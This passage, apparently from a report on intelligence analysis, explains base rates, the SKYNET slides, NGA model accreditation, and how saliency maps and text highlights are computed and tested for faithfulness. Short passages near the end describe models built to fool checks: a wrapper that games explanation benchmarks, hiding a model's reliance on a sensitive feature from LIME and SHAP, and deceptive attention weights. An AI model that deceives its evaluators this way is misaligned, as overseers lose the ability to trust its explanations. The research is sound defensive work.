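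Independence means that a false alarm by the detector does not make a false alarm by the radar more likely. This assumption often fails. For example, a crane that looks like a launcher in a photograph can also look like one on radar because of its long metal boom. If the radar flags 20 percent of the vehicles that the detector wrongly flags, instead of 4 percent, its ratio drops from 20 to 4 and the probability reaches only about 26 percent. A second model trained on the same pictures could make exactly the same mistakes and add no information.

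The analyst's look at the image is also less independent than it seems, because the analyst sees the same photograph after the software has drawn a box and suggested an answer. In the quarry case, the reporting on a nearby missile unit was the best candidate for independent evidence, but only if it was not based on an earlier detection by the same model. The analyst can check this in the log of data and model versions, so traceability is useful to the analyst as well as to the inspector.

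Corroboration also takes time. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes analysts who may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for the sources to be validated. A customer who has seen the detection box will be tempted to act before the radar satellite passes over.

### The SKYNET slides

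The best-documented public example of a rare target in a large population is *SKYNET*, a set of classified NSA slides dated June 5, 2012, which The Intercept published in May 2015. The NSA team wanted to use phone records to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It started with the phones of a handful of known couriers and looked for others that behaved similarly, using 80 features such as travel and calling patterns. The population was about 55 million phone identifiers, called selectors, that had been seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

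The team had seven known courier phones. It held out each one in turn, trained a model on the other six and on 100,000 randomly chosen phones that it assumed did not belong to couriers, and then scored the held-out phone. A simple method that measured distance from the average courier flagged at least 20 percent of everyone else at a threshold that missed half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.18 percent at the same miss rate. The team then added phones from the agency's own reports that contained the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

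Those figures are less impressive when multiplied by the population. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18 percent of 55 million is about 99,000 phones. At 0.008 percent, it is 4,400. The share of correct flags depends heavily on the number of couriers, which the slides do not estimate.

| Assumed number of couriers' phones among the 55 million | Correct flags at 0.18% false alarms | Correct flags at 0.008% false alarms |
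|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

The lower rate gives a likelihood ratio of 6,250, seventy times that of the launcher detector. Even so, assuming there are 1,000 couriers, nine in ten flags would be wrong.

The rates are uncertain. With seven couriers, a 50 percent miss rate depends on finding three or four phones. Adding the extra training phones lowered the false-alarm rate, but the known couriers' mean reciprocal rank, another measure in the slides, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The model may also have learned the agency's idea of suspicious travel, because the team had used travel to choose the extra phones.

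The team also ran the models on all 55 million phones. Among the 500 highest scorers, 21 were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance, whereas a random draw of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. The team took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The result shows that the model picked out phones that interested the NSA, but not that they belonged to couriers, and nobody had established who owned the other 479.

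One high scorer illustrates the gap between average and individual accuracy. According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies, and he later sued the US government. A reporter who meets militants may well have the same travel and calling patterns as a courier. A faithful explanation of Zaidan's score would have pointed to those patterns, and an analyst could have found it convincing. To tell a reporter from a courier, the analyst needed information about Zaidan's work, and the slide did note that he worked for Al Jazeera.

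Critics and defenders disagree about both the quality of the test and the use of the results. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*). ZME Science quoted a harsher criticism, that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it trained on. That criticism does not apply to the couriers, since the team held each one out of training before testing the model on it. The slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 other phones were also new to the model when the team measured false alarms.

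The most serious allegation is that SKYNET led to the killing of innocent people. Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* pairs the slides with a remark by a former director of the CIA and NSA that "we kill people based on metadata". The slides show the model suggesting phones for the NSA to examine and do not mention strikes. MTV Lebanon's *Guns Don't Kill People, Algorithms Do that Now* describes a chain of human approval for drone strikes in which, according to one leaked slide, the president took 58 days on average to approve a target. It infers that a SKYNET score was probably one consideration among several. Popular Science noted that nobody outside the NSA knew whether the agency had refined the method, dropped it or put it to use. The arithmetic behind the estimate of thousands of wrongly flagged phones is sound, but nothing in the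 slides supports the claim that those flags led to deaths.

### How NGA accredits models and labels their products

NGA has gone furthest in public towards a formal version of the track-record argument. In August 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot programme, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), to set what DefenseScoop (2024) described as a new government standard for judging the robustness and reliability of computer-vision models. The agency uses it to evaluate "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). Good procedures make a good model more likely, but a team that follows them could still have missed the gravel pads, and no accreditor can know the base rate in the region where an analyst will run the model next year.

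Whitworth linked the programme to targeting, since NGA's analysis often supports military strikes, and said that accreditation would help the agency follow the law, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024). NGA has since listed AGAIM among its chief AI officer's responsibilities, along with a training programme on responsible AI.

In most of NGA's accounts, the models show people where to look. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven, the agency's main computer-vision programme, directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time and has brought models closer to human accuracy or beyond it. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes an official who wants information to reach analysts in minutes instead of hours, and notes that algorithms are limited in interpreting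 context.

No analyst looks at products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" before they leave the agency. Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know this (Freedberg, 2025). The label is valuable to customers because it discloses the missing check, but it would be more useful if it also gave the error rate and the base rate. The same accredited model may be right nearly every time when it counts aircraft at a busy airbase, but its reports of a launcher on an empty border would usually be wrong.

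### Cues, judgments and strikes

Customers of intelligence already rely on work that they cannot check. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can observe and interpret what they cannot, such as an enemy's missiles. By this reasoning, relying on a detector is one more delegation in a chain that already includes satellites and analysts, and it would be inconsistent to demand a transparency from it that nobody demands from an analyst's intuition. One difference is that a commander can ask an analyst why she thinks a vehicle is a launcher, and the analyst can change her mind as she answers.

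McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote his paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, holds that analysts must be able to "understand and interrogate" a system's output. He predicts that without this ability they will neither trust such tools nor use them successfully. His detailed requirements concern generative AI. A tool that summarises a surveillance report should separate the observed facts (the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street) from the characterisation (he drove "evasively"), and it should cite its sources so that the analyst can reproduce the finding. None of this requires the analyst to understand the model's weights. A launcher detection has no documents to cite, so to interrogate it an analyst would have to alter the image or run the detector on earlier pictures of the same quarry.

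Read that way, McMahon's demand is compatible with the reliability argument for many purposes. They conflict when he asks that analysts be able to explain how a result came about, which computational reliabilists think unnecessary for belief. How much that matters depends on what the agency intends to do with the detection. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true detection and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the detection is right satisfies

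p > C / (B + C)

If finding a launcher is worth a hundred times the few minutes an analyst loses on a false box, the threshold for opening the image is about 1 percent, and a detection that is right 8 percent of the time easily clears it. If striking a crane would be ten times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold for a strike is about 91 percent. The box alone falls far short of that, as does the box combined with the independent radar flag, at 64 percent.

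| Use of an unexplained detection | Harm if it is wrong | What can justify the use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which images people open first | Wasted minutes, and launchers in images that nobody opens | A test record and regular checks on low-ranked images |
| Pointing another sensor at the place | A wasted satellite pass | A test record and a rough base rate |
| Supporting a judgment that has other evidence | Too much confidence in the judgment | The same, with the model's part stated in the report |
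| Carrying a key judgment | A misled customer | Independent corroboration and some test of what drove the output |
| Supporting a strike | Deaths and destroyed property | Independent evidence about this particular vehicle, which a person has examined |

An explanation is more valuable further down the table because it can show that a detection belongs to a group the model often gets wrong. It cannot replace the second source, because even a faithful account of why the detector drew a box is still evidence about the detector. Passing the probability threshold is also not enough to justify a strike, because the law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify a target.

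These grades are hard to keep apart in practice because a cue can turn into evidence as a draft moves through an agency. The quarry analyst properly used the box as a cue to open the image. She could also count it once, at its proper weight, among the reasons for her judgment. But if the report on the missile unit had also begun with a detection by the same model, the commander would have received two reasons that seemed separate, although both came from the gravel pad.

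## Heat maps that show what an image model responded to

An analyst who suspects that the quarry detection came from the gravel pad needs to know which parts of the image raised the score. Developers usually show this with a saliency map, or heat map, whose warmest colours mark the pixels that contributed most to the score. Like any post-hoc explanation, the map can misrepresent how the network reached its result, and two methods can produce different maps for the same detection.

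### Grad-CAM

Many image detectors are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one pattern and produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Filters in the early layers respond to edges, and those in the last layers respond to larger things, such as a row of wheels.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned the last layer's feature maps into a single heat map. The software first computes the gradient of the launcher score y, which is how much y would change if one cell of a feature map rose slightly. It averages the gradient over all Z cells (i, j) of feature map A_k to get a weight for that feature map:

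w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose one filter responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.2, another responds to bare, flat ground and has a weight of 0.9, and a third responds to crane booms and has a weight of −0.5. A cell on the vehicle where the wheel filter outputs 3 gets 0.6. A cell on the pad where the ground filter outputs 2 gets 1.8, so the pad is three times as hot as the wheels. A cell on a boom where the boom filter outputs 3 gets −1.5, which becomes zero, so the map does not show evidence against a launcher.

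Grad-CAM is fast, but its maps are coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for some networks. Software smooths the grid over the full image, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Its inventors got finer detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that sends gradients back to individual pixels and discards the negative ones along the way. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

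### Integrated gradients

A feature's plain gradient can be zero even when the feature affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output.

Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank baseline image x′, usually all black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real image x. The software computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies by the difference between the real pixel and the baseline pixel:

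IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's score and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives x the full credit of 1. The pixel scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the network scores the quarry image 0.91 for a launcher and a black image 0.01, the pixel scores add up to 0.90. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

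Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a black pixel a score of zero, however the network used it, because the pixel equals the baseline. This is a problem for overhead images, because shadows are often nearly black, and so are smooth roads and water in radar images. If the detector had learned to recognise the long shadow of a launch tube, the map would leave the shadow almost blank. A different baseline would give a different map, and the mathematics does not determine which one is right.

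### Masking the image

Both gradient methods need access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, needed only its inputs and outputs. They covered random parts of the image with thousands of different masks and recorded the score each time. The importance of a pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

where I is the image, M_i is one of N masks with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for blacked-out ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, f is the score and E[M] is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. In words, S(λ) is roughly the average score over the masks that left the pixel visible. The masks start as small grids of random cells, which the software enlarges, blurs at the edges and shifts at random.

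A detector is harder to explain than a classifier because it returns many boxes, which move when part of the image disappears. *D-RISE*, from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, handles this by comparing the original detection with the most similar box in each masked image. The similarity replaces the score f in the formula:

similarity = IoU × cosine similarity of class probabilities × objectness

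IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Objectness is the detector's probability that the box contains any object. A mask's weight is the product of IoU, class similarity and objectness, so one low value is enough to make the weight low. If a mask hides the front of the vehicle and the new box has an IoU of 0.7, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, the mask gets a weight of 0.60.

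For the quarry image, the software might make 5,000 masks, each of which hides about half the picture. Suppose the average weights depend only on whether the vehicle and the pad (with its access track) are visible:

| Vehicle | Pad and track | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.91 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.88 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.10 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.05 |

The pad's importance is the average of the two rows where it is visible, about 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.51 for the vehicle. A bare hillside that has no influence gets the average of all four rows, 0.49. The finished map shows the pad in red and the vehicle in almost the same cool color as the hillside.

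With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took 70 seconds per image for one common detector and 170 seconds for another on its developers' graphics processor. At those speeds, the sixty images the analyst opens would take between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, and all 4,000 would take more than three days even with the faster detector. D-RISE can also explain a box that a person has drawn around something the detector missed, which the gradient methods cannot do in the same way. If the agency later learned that an unopened image contained a launcher, its developers could use this to check whether the network had responded to the vehicle at all.

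Masking has its own weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that a score may drop simply because the altered image, such as a half-blacked-out quarry, is unlike anything the network saw in training.

### Reading the map of the quarry

The map shows the analyst which part of the image the network responded to, but not why. The pad is flat, pale and rectangular, and the developers would need further experiments to find out which of those properties mattered. The map also cannot show whether the detection is right, because a real launcher on the same pad could produce the same colours.

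The map is still useful to an analyst who knows how the detector behaves on similar images. If the map shows the gravel pad in red, the analyst has a reason to use the likelihood ratio for vehicles on gravel pads, 1.8, instead of the overall ratio of 90, as long as someone has measured the gravel-pad ratio.

The map can also prevent double counting. Missile crews often park behind a revetment, an earth bank that shields the vehicle from blast. An analyst may cite the revetment as evidence, but may not count it as a reason separate from the detector's result if the map shows that the detector also responded to it.

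A heat map's resolution limits how precisely it can show what the detector responded to. If the detector processes squares 320 metres across and the masks are 16 cells wide, each cell covers 20 metres, which is longer than most launchers. A red patch of that size would cover the vehicle, its shadow and a strip of gravel. Finer masks help, but D-RISE then needs more of them.

### Spurious cues

A spurious cue correlates with the label in the training pictures but has no meaningful connection to the thing itself. Networks readily learn such cues. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of X-ray scanner and a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

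A network trained on overhead imagery can easily make the same mistake. Most pictures of launchers come from known bases, so the training set may contain very few launchers without a revetment, a pad or a security fence nearby. The network can then get most of its training examples right without learning what a launcher looks like. It could also learn cues that have no location in the image. If most of the launcher pictures came from one satellite, the network could learn the sharpness or colour balance of its images, and a heat map could not show that cue as a particular region.

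A detector can be right to use an object's surroundings as evidence. The detectors that Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues examined used ski poles to find skis and taps to find sinks. A revetment makes a launcher more likely in a region where the army uses revetments for launchers and little else, but it becomes a spurious cue if the detector is used in a region where farmers build similar banks around fuel tanks. Adebayo and colleagues say that telling whether a cue is spurious takes expertise. Here it takes knowledge of the region, which the heat map does not contain.

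The D-RISE team also planted a cue to test whether their maps would reveal it. They put a coloured dot at the corner of every box containing a fire hydrant or a stop sign and trained a detector on the altered pictures. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and the map highlighted the dot. But the researchers already knew about the dot, and it was easy to see.

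### Testing whether a map depends on the model

Researchers often grade maps by checking whether the hottest point lands on the object, a test called the pointing game. D-RISE passed it 97 percent of the time on a standard set of everyday photographs, against 52 percent for Grad-CAM. But the pointing game measures plausibility, so on the quarry image it would favor an unfaithful map that marked the vehicle over a faithful one that marked the pad. *RISE* proposed a better test, which deletes the hottest pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. On that test, D-RISE barely beat plain gradients (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better).

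In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests based on a more basic requirement, that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map after each step. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers they randomised. The unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels, taking into account whether each raised or lowered the score, lost its correlation with the original almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the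 researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what the objects look like and does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of correctly trained networks. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still marked much of the object, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

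*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this. *Sanity Checks* had used pictures that mostly contain one object, and an outline of that object looks reasonable whichever network produced it. The later paper reports experiments with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed in these experiments because it marked the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Both results can hold if the outcome of the test depends on the images as well as the method. A lone vehicle on bare ground is close to the case in which the test is hardest to interpret, so an agency would learn more from running it on crowded scenes.

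D-RISE passed the first test, since scrambling the weights made its maps unintelligible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to object detectors in general. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still mark the wrong region.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

The quarry detector's developers had no reason to suspect the pad. Adebayo and colleagues tested that situation in a 2022 study. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a cue (a small hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to one class in each set. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class that had the cue in training. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85 percent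 of the time and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time.

They then scored how similar pairs of heat maps were, with 0.2 to 0.4 indicating weak similarity and above 0.75 high. They tested four methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation but not Grad-CAM or masking.

When the image contained the tag, the maps of the spurious networks marked it fairly well. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, partly marked it too, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. An analyst who saw the tag marked could therefore not be sure that the network was using it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

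When the images did not contain the cue, the researchers compared the maps of spurious and normal networks and concluded that the methods gave no useful warning. The evidence is less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and a difference between the maps would not identify the tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure of how well explanations reveal unknown cues and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some of them.

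Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on spurious cues, and only some participants knew this was possible. For these classifiers, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants knew about the cues. Heat maps made people more hesitant, but the only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, knew what to look for and used TCAV instead, a method that measures how much a concept named by the user affects the output.

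These results suggest that heat maps are better at confirming a suspected problem than at revealing a new one. But a developer who already suspects that the detector relies on the pad can test this more directly. She can run the detector on pictures of empty pads, or add pads to pictures of trucks and count how often the answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tags. A heat map is most useful when it highlights something unexpected in an image that somebody was already checking, and the study gives little reason to count on that.

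### Heat maps in people's hands

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heat maps help people judge an image model's answers. They showed each of 320 lay participants an image with the model's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw three similar training images from the class the model had chosen. One set of heat maps came from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and has no connection to the model.

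| What participants saw besides the image and label | Correct, everyday objects | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and masking-based map (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and map unrelated to the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, the differences among the heat maps were not statistically significant, so a map with no connection to the model was about as useful as the real explanations. On dog breeds, which most participants could not tell apart, the masking-based maps and the similar images made people significantly less accurate.

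These figures come from a set of images in which two-thirds of the model's labels were wrong, some because the researchers had altered the images to fool it. When Nguyen and colleagues set the altered images aside and reweighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs, heat maps looked better for everyday objects. People who saw a heat map reached up to 89 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for people who saw only the confidence score and 81 percent for a fixed confidence threshold that accepted or rejected the model's labels. For dog breeds, people did worse than the threshold whether or not they saw a heat map.

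*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) was a larger study, with nearly 1,000 participants. It tested two heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, and two methods that compare parts of an image with typical examples. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a second task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but without its label, and had to pick the right one. They succeeded about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

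*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to give vague concepts fine-grained ratings and for hiding information that the example-based models use. Most of that criticism concerns the example-based methods and does not affect the four-way task with heat maps.

Recent studies have tested similar people on similar pictures. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) had 200 participants from 21 countries, recruited with no entry requirements, guess from a heat map which object in a photograph the model was focusing on. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had participants name an object from its heat map and then choose the clearest of several maps. Maps that pick out a recognisable object do better on both tasks, so a faithful map of the quarry would do badly.

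Published work from 2025 and 2026 that tests trained imagery analysts on satellite, radar or drone images is hard to find, and the studies above cannot substitute for it. Analysts know launchers far better than the participants knew dog breeds, so they might immediately be suspicious of a heat map that highlights a gravel pad. But they also know that launchers park on pads, so they might accept the same map as good evidence. Only an experiment with analysts, using detectors with deliberately planted faults, would show which happens more often.

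### XAITK-Saliency and defence testing

In US defence work, the people who read these maps are mainly those who build and test models. XAITK-Saliency, a free software toolkit from the company Kitware that grew out of DARPA's explainable AI programme, produces saliency maps for image classifiers, object detectors and other systems. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) names data scientists, researchers and machine-learning practitioners as the toolkit's main users. The toolkit relies on masking methods, including RISE and D-RISE. According to its documentation, these suit testing because testers may not have access to a model's internals.

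The toolkit is now part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of model-testing software from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes a one-year, $2.2 million second-phase award and a plan to combine saliency maps with a companion toolkit that degrades images to test a model's robustness. The companion toolkit grew out of earlier research with NGA. For the launcher detector, testers could blur the images or change the lighting until the detector failed, then look at the maps to see which region it had depended on. These accounts come from the software's maker. They show that the Pentagon paid for the software, but not how often testers use it or whether it has stopped a faulty model.

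Hu and colleagues illustrate the purpose of heat maps with two hypothetical aircraft detectors for overhead images, one that has learned to recognize wings and engines and another that has learned to recognize the shadow a particular aircraft casts. Both could score equally well on test images that resemble the training set, but the maps might show the difference. Their experiment compared two detectors trained on about 10,000 drone images. The maps differed even where the detections matched. For pedestrians, one detector relied more on the head and feet and the other on the torso. The researchers did not establish that either pattern made a detector more reliable on new images, and they left open whether the quality of a map predicts that reliability.

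Unlike an analyst on a night shift, a tester can compute heat maps for thousands of images, average them, and notice that the heat gathers outside the boxes. She can then alter the images to check whether the model really uses that cue, and return the model to its developers. If she gave the quarry analyst a written warning that the detector often mistakes heavy vehicles on gravel pads for launchers, the analyst would not need to see the maps.

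## Highlighted evidence in documents and intercepts

The quarry analyst also relied on reporting that placed a missile unit nearby. Suppose part of that reporting was an intercepted text message, one of 20,000 that an agency collected from the region overnight. A text model scored each message from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be about moving weapons, and an analyst had time to read 150. The intercepted message scored 0.90 and read: "The tubes come with the wheat truck on Thursday. Have the crane ready. The irrigation company wants its money by Friday." The software highlighted the words "tubes" and "crane".

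Highlighted words in a message serve the same purpose as a heat map on an image. They are a rationale, meaning the words or passages that the software presents as the grounds for its score, and they let an analyst see within seconds why a message may have ranked highly. As with heat maps, the highlighted words can look like good grounds for the score without having produced it.

### How software picks the words

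LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The software makes many copies of the message with random words deleted, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the copy still contains the first word and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other words. Copies that lost only a few words count for more in the fit. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the words' importance scores, and a negative weight marks a word that lowered the model's score. The formula is called a local surrogate because it approximates the model only for texts close to this one, so "tubes" could have a large weight here and almost none in the next message.

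SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A word's value is the average change in the score when the word joins the message, taken over every order in which the words could join:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's score across every order in which the words could join the message. Suppose a message consists of "tubes tonight", and the model gives an empty message 0.10, "tubes" 0.30, "tonight" 0.10 and both words 0.90. "Tubes" adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.80 if it joins second, so its value is 0.50. "Tonight" adds nothing if it joins first and 0.60 if it joins second, so its value is 0.30. The values add up to 0.80, the difference between the scores for the full message and an empty one,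 but they don't show that "tonight" raises the score only when "tubes" is present. A message of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so the software estimates the values from a sample of them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a model that detects toxic comments. When the model was right, SHAP highlighted insults and emotional words. On false alarms, it sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. The paper counts this as a weakness of SHAP, but if that word triggered the false alarm, the highlight was faithful. A reader could have checked the word in context and rejected the result.

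Attention weights take less computation because many text models already produce them. Such a model gives each word in a message a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much the word contributes to the list of numbers that represents the message. Software can then colour the words with the largest weights. *RECAST* (2021), which describes a tool for showing people why a model flagged their comment as toxic, reports 98.8 milliseconds per explanation with attention and 1.88 seconds with a gradient method. At those speeds, 20,000 messages would take about 33 minutes with attention and more than ten hours with gradients. The tool's developers marked words in 50 comments and found that both methods highlighted much the same ones, which is a test of plausibility.

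### Testing the highlights against the score

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of faithfulness for highlighted text. They assembled seven datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and checking claims against documents, in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. The measures themselves do not use those marks. They need only the model's scores for the full text, for the text without the highlighted words, and for the highlighted words alone:

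comprehensiveness = score(full text) − score(text without the highlights)

sufficiency = score(full text) − score(highlights alone)

If the highlighted words produced the score, deleting them should lower it a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should lower it very little (sufficiency close to zero).

The message about the tubes scores 0.90 in full. Suppose it scores 0.85 without "tubes" and "crane", and 0.40 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.50, so the highlights do not account for the score. Low comprehensiveness alone would not show this, because a message can contain the same evidence twice. If the message also mentioned "launch rails", the score might stay high without the two words, but the two words alone should then score high as well. Something else in the message must have produced most of the 0.90, perhaps a header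 showing which phone network it came from, if most of the weapons messages in the training data came from that network.

A score for the highlights alone also needs a baseline. If the model gives 0.40 to any two random words, "tubes" and "crane" contributed nothing by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ran their tests on random highlights too. The table gives their results on film reviews, averaged over highlights covering 1 to 50 percent of the text.

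| Method | Agreement with passages people marked (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random words | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's highlights matched human judgments best, while LIME's matched them hardly better than random highlights did. But deleting the words LIME highlighted lowered the score most. An agency that chose its software by asking analysts which highlights looked right would probably have picked attention.

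Both measures share the weakness of masking in images, because a message with its main words cut out is unlike the model's training data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far somebody could exploit this. They trained a second model to recognise whether a text was an original, a set of highlighted words or the remaining words. A wrapper passed originals to the real model, but gave highlighted words a score of 1 and remaining words a score of 0. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights on original texts did not change. Random highlights with the wrapper reached 0.65, against 0.38 for the best method without it.

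The wrapper was a deliberate trick, and the paper does not claim that any supplier uses one. Such a trick matters to an agency that buys a model it can't inspect and accepts the supplier's figures. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and others, who hid a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from both LIME and SHAP. The agency could partly protect itself by running its own tests with whole, natural messages, for instance by replacing "tubes" with "pipes" instead of leaving a gap.

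### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace, who both also worked on ERASER, found that attention weights often disagreed with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. They also found that very different weights could produce the same prediction. A reply published the same year was titled *Attention is not not Explanation*, which is a weaker claim than that attention does explain a model's output. DeYoung and colleagues suggest a likely reason why attention weights mislead. By the time a model weighs the word "crane", earlier layers have already mixed information from the neighbouring words into its representation. A large weight on "crane" may therefore reflect "irrigation", in which case highlighting "crane" would mark the wrong word as evidence. They add that researchers have trained models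 to show deceptive attention weights.

Defenders of attention highlights can point out that attention weights are part of the model's computation, unlike LIME's surrogate formula. But that does not make the weights a ranking of words by influence, and an analyst will read coloured words as such a ranking. The ERASER results support the critics on this point. When models checked claims against documents, the benchmark task closest to an analyst's, attention highlights scored 0.037 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.034 for random highlights and 0.212 for LIME. Attention did better on film reviews, so an agency would have to test it on its own messages before relying on it.

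### Models that choose a passage and then decide from it

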